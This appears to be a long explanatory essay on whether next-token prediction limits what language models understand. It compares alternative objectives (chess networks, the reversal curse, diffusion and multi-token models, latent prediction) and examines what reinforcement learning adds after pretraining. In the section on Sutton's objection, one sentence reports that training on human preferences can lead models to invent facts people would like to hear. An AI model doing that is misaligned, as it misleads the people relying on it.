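To compare objectives fairly, researchers should train networks of the same architecture and size on the same data with the same amount of computation. This is difficult. Masked models, for example, learn to fill in hidden tokens. If researchers hide half the tokens on average, one pass through a text gives a masked model half as many predictions to learn from as a left-to-right model. Other objectives supply information that is not in the data, such as a list of every legal move in a game, so any improvement may come from that extra information.

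Losses aren't comparable between networks trained on different objectives, because guessing a missing word is easier from the text on both sides than from only the text before it. Researchers therefore need to test what the networks represent and how they handle unfamiliar cases, as well as how well they score.

Most alternatives to next-token prediction still train a model to predict what people wrote, whether by filling in blanks, reading backwards or predicting several tokens at once. A more radical alternative is to train it to predict something other than text, such as the state of a game board or its own later internal activity. If the problem with next-token prediction is that text leaves out important facts about the world, predicting the same text in a different order won't add those facts.

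### Four objectives for chess

Balogh and Jelasity came close to a fair comparison of objectives by training 24 chess networks, one for each combination of six collections of games and four objectives. Each network had the same design, with 86 million weights, and trained for three passes through its collection. Three collections contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million games of random legal moves. The others contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games that the program Stockfish played against other programs, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess.

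The first objective was ordinary next-token prediction, with one token for the square a piece leaves and another for the square it reaches. The second was to predict all the legal moves. White can start a game by moving any of eight pawns or two knights, so the target gives each of their ten squares a probability of 0.1, whichever piece White actually moved. If White moved the knight from b1, the target for the next token gives a3 and c3 a probability of 0.5 each. The other two objectives each added a second task to one of these, reporting the whole board through a linear probe trained along with the network.

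The researchers then had the networks play against opponents that tried to make them fail. The strongest opponent looked for the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. A network failed if it made an illegal move or wrongly declared the game over. For the two largest collections of random and human games, with each token drawn from the network's four likeliest, the results were:

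| Objective | Random games: legal moves | Random games: failures | Human games: legal moves | Human games: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 99.86% | 96% | 99.85% | 65% |
| All legal moves | 99.85% | 97% | 99.98% | 98% |
| Next token and board | 99.85% | 96% | 99.83% | 62% |
| All legal moves and board | 99.89% | 96% | 99.97% | 98% |

The second objective encodes the rules much more directly than the first, and on human games the network trained with it made fewer illegal moves in ordinary play. But it failed far more often against the strongest opponent.

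Much of this difference probably comes from the length of the games. The training data excluded games longer than 150 moves, counting each player's moves separately, and many networks broke down soon after that point. A network that imitates human players usually finishes a game well before then, while one that treats all legal moves alike does not. Against an opponent that moved at random, games lasted an average of 50 moves after the opening for the next-token network and 132 for the network trained on all legal moves. Nearly all the networks trained on 10 million random games eventually failed, but training on all legal moves delayed the failure. When these networks always played the move they rated most likely, games against the strongest opponent lasted an average of 81.4 moves with this objective and 51.5 with next-token prediction.

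The next-token network trained on human games was also less reliable than it looked. When games began with familiar openings and the network always played its most likely move, the strongest opponent made it fail in under 40% of them. When the researchers began the games with 60 random legal moves instead, the failure rate rose to 86%. The network had done well partly because its good moves kept the game in positions like those in its training data.

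Training the networks to report the board made it much easier for the probe to read. For next-token prediction on 10 million random games, the probe's accuracy rose from 95.5% of squares to almost 100%, but the failure rate stayed at 96%. The researchers also tried an opponent that chose moves to mislead the probe, though it was usually one of the weaker opponents. If the network had been choosing its moves from the board that the probe read, its illegal moves should have been legal on that board. For the next-token network trained on 10 million random games, only 14% of the illegal moves that this opponent provoked were legal on the probe's board.

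Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks the readable board had no causal role in predicting moves. This may go too far, because they read the board from the final layer, and the network may already have used the information in an earlier one, as Elazar and colleagues suggested for phrase boundaries in BERT. They also did not test whether editing the board inside the network changed its moves, as it did in Othello-GPT. Their results do show that the board can be read almost perfectly from a network that still makes illegal moves.

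Balogh and Jelasity repeated the study with 24 networks that used the Llama architecture, and these were even easier to defeat. But some of them, especially those trained on all legal moves, could still find legal moves after move 150. Balogh and Jelasity suspect this is because the Llama architecture represents positions in a sequence differently. If so, part of what looked like a weakness of the objective came from the architecture.

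### "A is B" and "B is A"

Training a left-to-right network on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" teaches it to predict the description from the name, but not the name from the description, so it might have trouble with the question "Who was the first woman to travel to space?"

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) confirmed this with invented people. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each. When the training sentences gave the description first, the largest model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time. When the sentences gave the name first, it never could, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models, more facts and examples of other facts in both orders did not help.

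Models can easily reverse a fact that appears in their prompt, so they don't lack the logic. The difficulty is in using a fact stored in the weights. Bayes' rule shows that the stored information would be enough in principle:

$$p(\text{name}\mid\text{description})=\frac{p(\text{description}\mid\text{name})\,p(\text{name})}{\sum_{n}p(\text{description}\mid n)\,p(n)}$$

A program could compute the probability the network assigns to "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" after each name in turn, and choose the name that makes it highest. It would probably find Daphne Barrington. The network has no such procedure for producing a name from the description. By the working definition, this is a gap in its understanding, because it doesn't use the fact that identity holds in both directions. But the gap is smaller than if it had never learned that Barrington is the director.

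The same pattern appears with real people. Given ten tries at each question, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. Base models from the first Llama family showed a similar gap, so post-training can't be the whole explanation. The researchers could not check the models' training data, but text about the pair probably mentions the son first far more often. They also cite Allen-Zhu and Li, who found the same failure in models trained from scratch.

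Researchers can reduce the reversal curse without giving up next-token prediction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and on the same text backwards, keeping strings such as names intact (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024). These models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computation. Golovneva and colleagues argue that more text alone wouldn't solve the problem, because most facts are rare (Zipf's law) and a fact that appears only a few times may always appear in the same order.

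Besides order, another obstacle is that a relationship can have more than one answer. Detkov and Thomson tested whether transformers could infer children from parents and vice versa in artificial family trees, using the method that hides intermediate states. When every parent had exactly one child, the transformer got 99% of the missing relationships right. When each parent had a 10% chance of a second child, it got 63% right, and when the chance was 75% or more, it got at most 3% right. If Mary has two children, knowing that Tom's parent is Mary doesn't determine who "Mary's child" is, so a rule that reverses the step from child to parent no longer works.

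### Masked and diffusion models

A masked diffusion model learns to restore hidden tokens in text, with the share hidden varying randomly from none to all. To write, it starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps. LLaDA, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a large language model of this kind. Because such models use text on both sides of a gap, they should be better than next-token predictors at reversing facts, such as inferring "B is A" after training on "A is B".

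There is some evidence that changing the pretraining objective reduces the reversal failure. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) cites work, including *DiffER* (2026), that found a much weaker failure in diffusion models than in comparable left-to-right models. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported that GLM, which learned to fill in missing stretches of text, scored about 80% on a reversal test on which Llama scored 0%. The two models differ in more than their objectives, so this comparison is less telling than the finding that a different fine-tuning method raised Llama's own accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

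Jeon and colleagues argue that the objective alone can't explain the advantage. Suppose a masked model trains on "Power is Knowledge". When "Power" is hidden, the model learns to fill the gap in "___ is Knowledge", which does train it to get from "Knowledge" to "Power". But the reversed question is "Knowledge is ___", and the training sentence never puts "Knowledge" before the gap.

They explain the transfer with a network that has only one layer. When token B is at position j and the gap is at position i, B adds this amount to the score of answer A:

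$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

Y is how strongly B suggests A, and α is how much attention the gap gives to B. Suppose training on "___ is Knowledge" raises Y for "Power" to 4. If α is 0.5 when "Knowledge" is to the right of the gap and 0.3 when it is to the left, "Knowledge" adds 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the score of "Power" in the first case and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 in the second. Training in one direction therefore also helps with the reversed question, because both use the same Y.

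This works only if the position of "Knowledge" doesn't affect Y, which depends on how the architecture represents positions. Some designs add a pattern for each absolute position to the token itself, so the same token provides different evidence in different places. In others, such as RoPE and ALiBi, relative position affects only the attention. Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer networks on pairs such as "d" and "D", always in that order, with zeros filling the other places. For sequences of ten tokens, the percentages of correct answers were:

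| Objective | Positions | Same order | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | GPT-2 style | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| Masked | Absolute | 98.3 | 11.5 |
| Masked | RoPE | 99.3 | 43.1 |
| Masked | ALiBi | 99.7 | 99.8 |

The masked networks all have the same objective, but their reversed scores range from 11.5% to 99.8%. GPT-2's design uses absolute positions, so the fairest comparison in the table is probably between 0% and 11.5%. The objective makes some difference there, but how the network represents positions makes a larger one.

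A high score on this test doesn't necessarily show that a network understands which relations are reversible. "Tereshkova was the first woman in space" stays true when reversed, but "every dog is an animal" doesn't. A network that largely ignores order would do well on the pairs of letters, but it might also reverse the second sentence into "every animal is a dog". Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover such harmful reversals, or how a model learns that "parent" is the inverse of "child". A better test would include relations that a model should not reverse.

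When LLaDA was fine-tuned on sentences about parents and children in one order only, the probability of the correct name in the reversed sentence rose steadily during training but stayed below the probability in the original order. So transfer to the reversed order also happens in a large model, but it is incomplete.

### Predicting several tokens at once

In multi-token prediction, which Gloeckle and colleagues described in 2024, a network learns to predict several upcoming tokens from one internal state, though it still writes one token at a time. *Toward Consistent World Models* (Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which analysed how the next-token loss treats two routes to the same corner, also tests multi-token prediction. Two routes that meet at a corner and part again may still share a later token, so training a network to predict that token encourages it to represent the two situations alike.

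The method can also teach a network connections that don't exist. Suppose the training routes are A–C–E and B–D–E. A network that predicts two steps ahead learns that both C and D lead to E. In a very simple model, Zhong and colleagues found that this also strengthened the step from A to D, which appears in no training route, because D leads to the right destination. On a random network of 100 places, predicting four tokens instead of one lowered the total probability the network gave to legal steps from 99.5% to 98.5% in test cases with a tempting shortcut.

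To discourage such shortcuts, they added a loss on the network's internal activity. When the network predicts several steps ahead, its predicted internal state should match the state it actually reaches after receiving the real tokens in between. They then repeated the taxi experiment on shortest routes through Manhattan. As before, a perfect score in the first three columns is 1, and the last column gives the share of routes completed with 1% of turns replaced:

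| Training | Same corner treated alike | Differences drawn that are real | Real differences drawn | Detours completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.108 | 0.357 | 0.210 | 69% |
| Next 4 tokens | 0.119 | 0.298 | 0.195 | 71% |
| Next 8 tokens | 0.114 | 0.293 | 0.182 | 72% |
| Next 4 tokens and internal states | 0.135 | 0.327 | 0.213 | 73% |
| Next 8 tokens and internal states | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.201 | 73% |

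Predicting more tokens made the network slightly better at handling detours but worse at telling corners apart. The gain in the first column is no larger than the reported uncertainty of about 0.011. Adding the loss on internal states helped more, but even the best network treated the same corner alike only 14% of the time. A linear probe's accuracy at reading the current corner rose from 93% to 96% when the network predicted either four or eight tokens. As with the chess networks, behaviour did not improve comparably when the state became easier to read.

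In the original taxi study, which used ordinary next-token prediction, training on random walks instead of shortest routes made a far larger difference to these three measures. But the random-walk network also had many more routes to learn from, so the study doesn't separate the effect of the kind of data from that of the amount.

### Predicting internal states

Yann LeCun has proposed going further and training models mainly to predict internal states. He argues that much of the detail in data is unpredictable and unimportant. "The rain stopped" and "it quit raining" describe the same event, but a token predictor that expects one is penalized if the writer chose the other. A network that predicts an internal representation of the next sentence could treat them as the same.

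A network can meet this objective without learning anything if it represents every sentence by the same numbers, because it can then predict the next representation perfectly. Developers prevent this in various ways, such as keeping the loss from adjusting the target or penalising representations that don't spread out in all directions.

Wang, Cai and Hong (2026) raise a different problem in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*. A network that learns to minimise the squared error in predicting its next internal state learns to predict the average outcome. If a car is equally likely to turn left or right at a junction, the average is straight ahead, where there may be a wall. To simulate the car, a model needs the probability of each turn.

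The problem can grow when a network takes its own predictions as input. Wang and colleagues give the example of a quantity whose next value is the square of its present value plus random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. If the quantity starts at 0, the best prediction for the next step is 0, and squaring that gives a prediction of 0 for the step after. But the real value after one step varies around 0 and its square averages 1, so the correct average after two steps is 1. The two-step prediction is therefore too low, even though each single-step prediction was the best possible.

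Their simplest experiment uses a quantity that shrinks to 0.9 of its value at each step and then receives similar noise. If σ² is the variance of the noise, the average squared error of a prediction K steps ahead is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1-0.9^{2K}}{1-0.9^2}$$

The measured error was about 1 when predicting one step ahead and 5.1 when predicting 16. Training on eight steps at once didn't lower the error, and neither did using the true value of 0.9. The error grows because the noise is unpredictable, not because of bad training, so a low error on one step is weak evidence of accuracy further ahead.

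Next-token prediction avoids the junction problem because the model can give "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each, sample one, and continue from there. The criticism applies to methods that predict a single point, and would not apply to a method that predicted a distribution over internal states.

Another of their experiments shows that what a network receives can matter more than how far ahead it predicts. A point moves round a circle, but the network receives only its horizontal position. One reading isn't enough to tell whether the point is in the upper or lower half, so the network can't tell which way it will go. When the network received only the current reading, its average squared error 16 steps ahead was 0.778. Giving it the last eight readings reduced the error to 0.056, even though it was still trained to predict one step at a time. These experiments use small artificial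 time series, so they don't show whether predicting internal states would improve a language model. But a transformer already receives many earlier tokens, so its training objective wouldn't be the obstacle in a case like this.

### The objective compared with data and scale

The chess study varied both the objective and the amount of data, so their effects can be compared directly. With next-token prediction, raising the number of random games from 500,000 to 10 million cut the share of illegal moves in ordinary play from 3.66% to 0.14%. With 10 million random games, the share ranged only from 0.11% to 0.15% across the four objectives. The objective mattered more on human games, where predicting all legal moves cut the share from 0.15% to 0.02%. Human games seldom contain bad but legal moves, and this objective supplies them, so the improvement may be due to extra information about the rules.

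Detkov and Thomson found the opposite in their artificial worlds, where larger networks and longer training didn't help but hiding the intermediate states did. Hiding the states also helped recurrent networks and another alternative to transformers. The effect was smaller in a simulated house, where a network had to predict what a camera would show after each step. Hiding the intermediate pictures raised accuracy from 50% to 83% on a task that relied on a step back undoing a step forward, and from 51% to 93% on one that relied on going forward and then right leading to the same place as going right and then forward.

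These results are compatible. More data helps if it gives the network more practice at something its training already requires. A network of any size that can get every training answer by recalling single moves gains little from more of the same data, and a change that forces it to combine moves can then make a large difference. That change can be to the loss, to the network's input (for example, hiding the intermediate states) or to its data (for example, reversing a text).

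Nearly all this evidence comes from small networks, so we can't infer from it how much a large language model would gain from another objective. Ordinary text already states many common facts in both orders and often leaves out steps that the reader has to supply. Next-token prediction on such text may therefore provide some of the practice that these experiments had to add, though probably much less for rare facts.

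## What reinforcement learning after pretraining shows about the limit

Developers of the largest language models have mostly kept next-token prediction for pretraining and added reinforcement learning afterwards. The resulting systems are evidence against the view that a model trained first to predict text can never do hard intellectual work. In September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI.

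That score doesn't show that prediction alone is enough, because developers also train such systems with rewards for correct answers, and a sceptic could credit the whole success to those rewards. In 2024 The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* argued that reinforcement learning was already making "glorified autocomplete" a poor description of language models. But it also reported that GPT-4's base model scored 90% on a microeconomics exam, while the version trained on human preferences scored 77%. The two did about equally well on a wide range of tests. GPT-4 had therefore learned what it needed for the exam from prediction, and training on human preferences added nothing, although rewards for correct answers might do more.

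### What a reward can teach

To train a model on correct answers, developers have it write several answers to the same problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula that a common method uses to weight each answer:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

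Suppose two of eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

During reinforcement learning, the model learns only from answers it has produced itself. On one reading, rewards only make the model do reliably what prediction had already taught it to do occasionally. On another, small improvements build on each other until the model can do things that prediction had not taught it. The first reading implies that reward-trained models gained most of their abilities in pretraining, so it is awkward for someone who doubts how much prediction can teach.

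### Many attempts at each problem

Researchers try to separate these readings by giving both models many attempts. The measure pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If its chance of solving a problem on each attempt is p, its chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves one of them 20% of the time and the other 5% of the time. After reward training, it solves the easier one 90% of the time and the harder one never. The averages are:

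| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.5% | 64.7% | 99.7% |
| Reward-trained model | 45.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. On one set of competition problems, the base model Qwen2.5-7B solved 10.2% on a single attempt and 69.1% within 256 attempts. After 450 steps of reward training, the figures were 28.3% and 63.9%. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, another reward-trained version solved 19, and the base model solved those 19 and four more.

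With so many attempts, a model may guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions. They found valid reasoning in at least one solution to 24 of the 25 hardest school problems that a base model solved. Their standard may have been generous, though. In one solution that they print as correct, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then uses 805 where it needs 905. The two mistakes cancel out, so it reaches the right answer, 73.

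A high pass@k can also show only so much, since a network gives every token some probability and would write any solution given enough attempts. Even at 256 attempts, a single success is weak evidence of understanding in the working sense, because someone else has to pick out the right answer. The result is consistent with a base model that has the pieces of a method but seldom puts them together properly.

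*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the first reading on easier material. The study examined 29 school problems that a small model got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. The base model solved about 78% of them within eight attempts and all 29 within 64. But 2,000 further steps of training raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper describes as a modest gain in reasoning.

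If reward training only makes likely answers more likely, sampling differently from the base model should work as well. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) favours whole answers to which the base model already gives a high probability. If the method raises probabilities to the fourth power, for example, an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The paper reports that this matched reward training on single attempts. However, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tried the method with another base model on 90 competition problems, and accuracy was 10.0% with or without it.

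Yue and colleagues found that a model could solve a wider range of problems after fine-tuning on worked solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Such fine-tuning is next-token prediction, so in this case predicting better text widened the range more than training with rewards did. But DeepSeek-R1 had learned from rewards, which may explain part of the gain.

### Abilities the starting model did not show

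Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for an ability that a model clearly lacked in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They turned Manufactoria, an old computer game about machines that sort robots by their coloured tapes, into a programming language that no model could have seen. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model failed all 100 test problems, with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reward training also failed, because no attempt earned a reward.

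The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, and after this warm-up they rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model almost never succeeded. Then its success rate rose sharply, and by the end it solved all the test problems. Its original chance of success may not have been exactly zero, since a model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts would probably have failed in all 12,800. But going from that rate to near-certainty is far more than becoming more consistent at something the model could already sometimes do.

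The Qwen3 model had already been through post-training, so this experiment doesn't compare training with rewards to training on prediction alone. In a separate task about bouncing balls, the trained models also did badly when a problem called for a qualitatively different solution. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier project, ProRL, as further evidence that rewards can extend a model's abilities, in that case on letter puzzles.

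The cleanest comparison is in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained small models from scratch on arithmetic word problems that took two to ten operations, so they knew exactly what the models had been trained on. They counted a solution only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses. On problems of the same length as those in pretraining, reinforcement learning improved the success rate on single attempts but not pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. When they instead rewarded solutions to problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, pass@128 rose on those problems and also on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved.

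Rewards still depended on what the model had learned from prediction. Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the pretraining text used a particular setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Rewards helped the model carry its skills over to that setting when the share was 1%, but not when it was 0.1% or less. This fits the formula for weighting answers, since a model needs some early successes before rewards can build on them. A batch of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of including a success if the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, but a 0.16% chance if it succeeds once in 10,000.

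Studies from 2026 disagree about how much a model must learn before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model fine-tuned on examples of two-part problems then learned from rewards to solve problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, it didn't improve, even though it could do each part separately. The paper cites other research that found rewards could teach a model to combine skills it already had.

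Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, suggest that rewards add more when a model can act. They trained a model to answer questions with a search tool, including ones like "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", where the second search depends on the result of the first. On 100 questions of this kind, with 64 attempts each, the reward-trained model solved five that the starting model didn't and failed one that the starting model solved. This evidence is thin, because a split at least that uneven would happen 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely.

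Some gains from reinforcement learning appear because the starting models run out of tokens before they finish answering. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 reward-trained models with the models they started from and found this problem in many of the starting models. On problems where reward training had seemed to help most under a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%. With about 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%. Where the starting models already had enough tokens, reward training mainly made them answer correctly more often. Problems that only the trained models could solve added at most 2.1 percentage points. But the starting models had already learned to reason at length, so the study measures what further reward training adds to such models, not what it adds to a model trained only on next-token prediction.

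The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that how far the starting model limits reward training depends on the model, the task and the length of training. These results fit that conclusion. Rewards usually make a model more reliable at what it could already do, and under favourable conditions they extend what it can do. None of the studies can show how much of Astra's score came from each effect, because that would require testing its base model.

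### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, raised a more basic objection in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that predicting what people say gives a model neither a goal nor a ground truth. A model trained this way learns what a person would say next, which may be false, and it never acts on the world to see what happens.

The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy replied that pretraining can serve as a crude substitute for evolution, giving a model a head start before it learns from rewards. Sutton had rejected a similar suggestion from Patel, arguing that nothing counts as prior knowledge unless there is a truth for it to be about. Zhang and colleagues' results favour Karpathy. Their models could learn from rewards in a new setting only if they had first been trained on a little text about it, so what they learned from text did serve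 as prior knowledge.

Another reply is that current systems do get a goal and a ground truth, at least in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. This reply leaves Sutton's point about pretraining unchallenged, and it doesn't apply to every subject. When no such check exists, developers often use human preferences instead, which The New Atlantis points out can lead models to invent facts that people would like to hear.

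Sutton objects to the lack of a goal, but a goal doesn't seem necessary for understanding in the working sense. Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation to find legal moves, though nobody trained it to win. His other complaint, the lack of ground truth, is more serious because a model can lower its loss by repeating writers' mistakes. Yue and colleagues think models might get beyond their pretraining by interacting with an environment over many steps. Sutton and David Silver have called this kind of learning the beginning of an "era of experience".

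### Rewards inside pretraining

Some researchers have tried to use rewards on ordinary text. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a model reason in writing before predicting the next token, and rewarded it when the prediction matched the text. It predicted 23.8% of the hardest tokens correctly, compared with 20.4% for the original model without written reasoning. But they started from a model that could already reason at length and trained it only on competition mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show that rewards could replace ordinary pretraining.

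Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, started from a base model and rewarded each written thought by how much it helped with the next token:

$$r=\log_2 p(\text{token}\mid\text{context, thought})-\log_2 \bar p(\text{token}\mid\text{context})$$

The probability without the thought comes from an average of slightly earlier versions of the same model. If the thought raises the probability of the actual next token from 0.25 to 0.5, the reward is 1 bit. The reward averaged over the possible next tokens equals the reduction in cross-entropy loss, so the model learns to think in ways that improve its next-token predictions.

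The model that had learned from rewards averaged 36.0% on tests of mathematics and science, compared with 30.9% for a copy that continued ordinary pretraining on the same text. Most of the difference came from science and general knowledge, where ordinary pretraining had made the copy worse. In mathematics, the scores were 31.7% and 30.8%. After both models received identical post-training, the one that had learned from rewards still led overall, by 42.5% to 39.9%.

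These methods make it harder to distinguish prediction from reinforcement learning, and *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) goes further by treating cross-entropy as a special case of a reward. For example, suppose a model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.25. The model samples a token from its predicted distribution and gets a reward of 4 if the token is correct and 0 otherwise. Its average reward is 1, and the average change to its weights is the same as in ordinary next-token training.

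The source of the correction matters more than whether we call it a reward. In both pretraining experiments, the reward still depends on what somebody wrote, so Sutton's complaint about ground truth applies to them as much as to ordinary pretraining. By contrast, a program that runs a model's code can reject an answer that most writers would have given. Anyone who claims that next-token prediction can't produce understanding therefore needs to say whether the obstacle is the loss, training only on other people's text, or the text itself.
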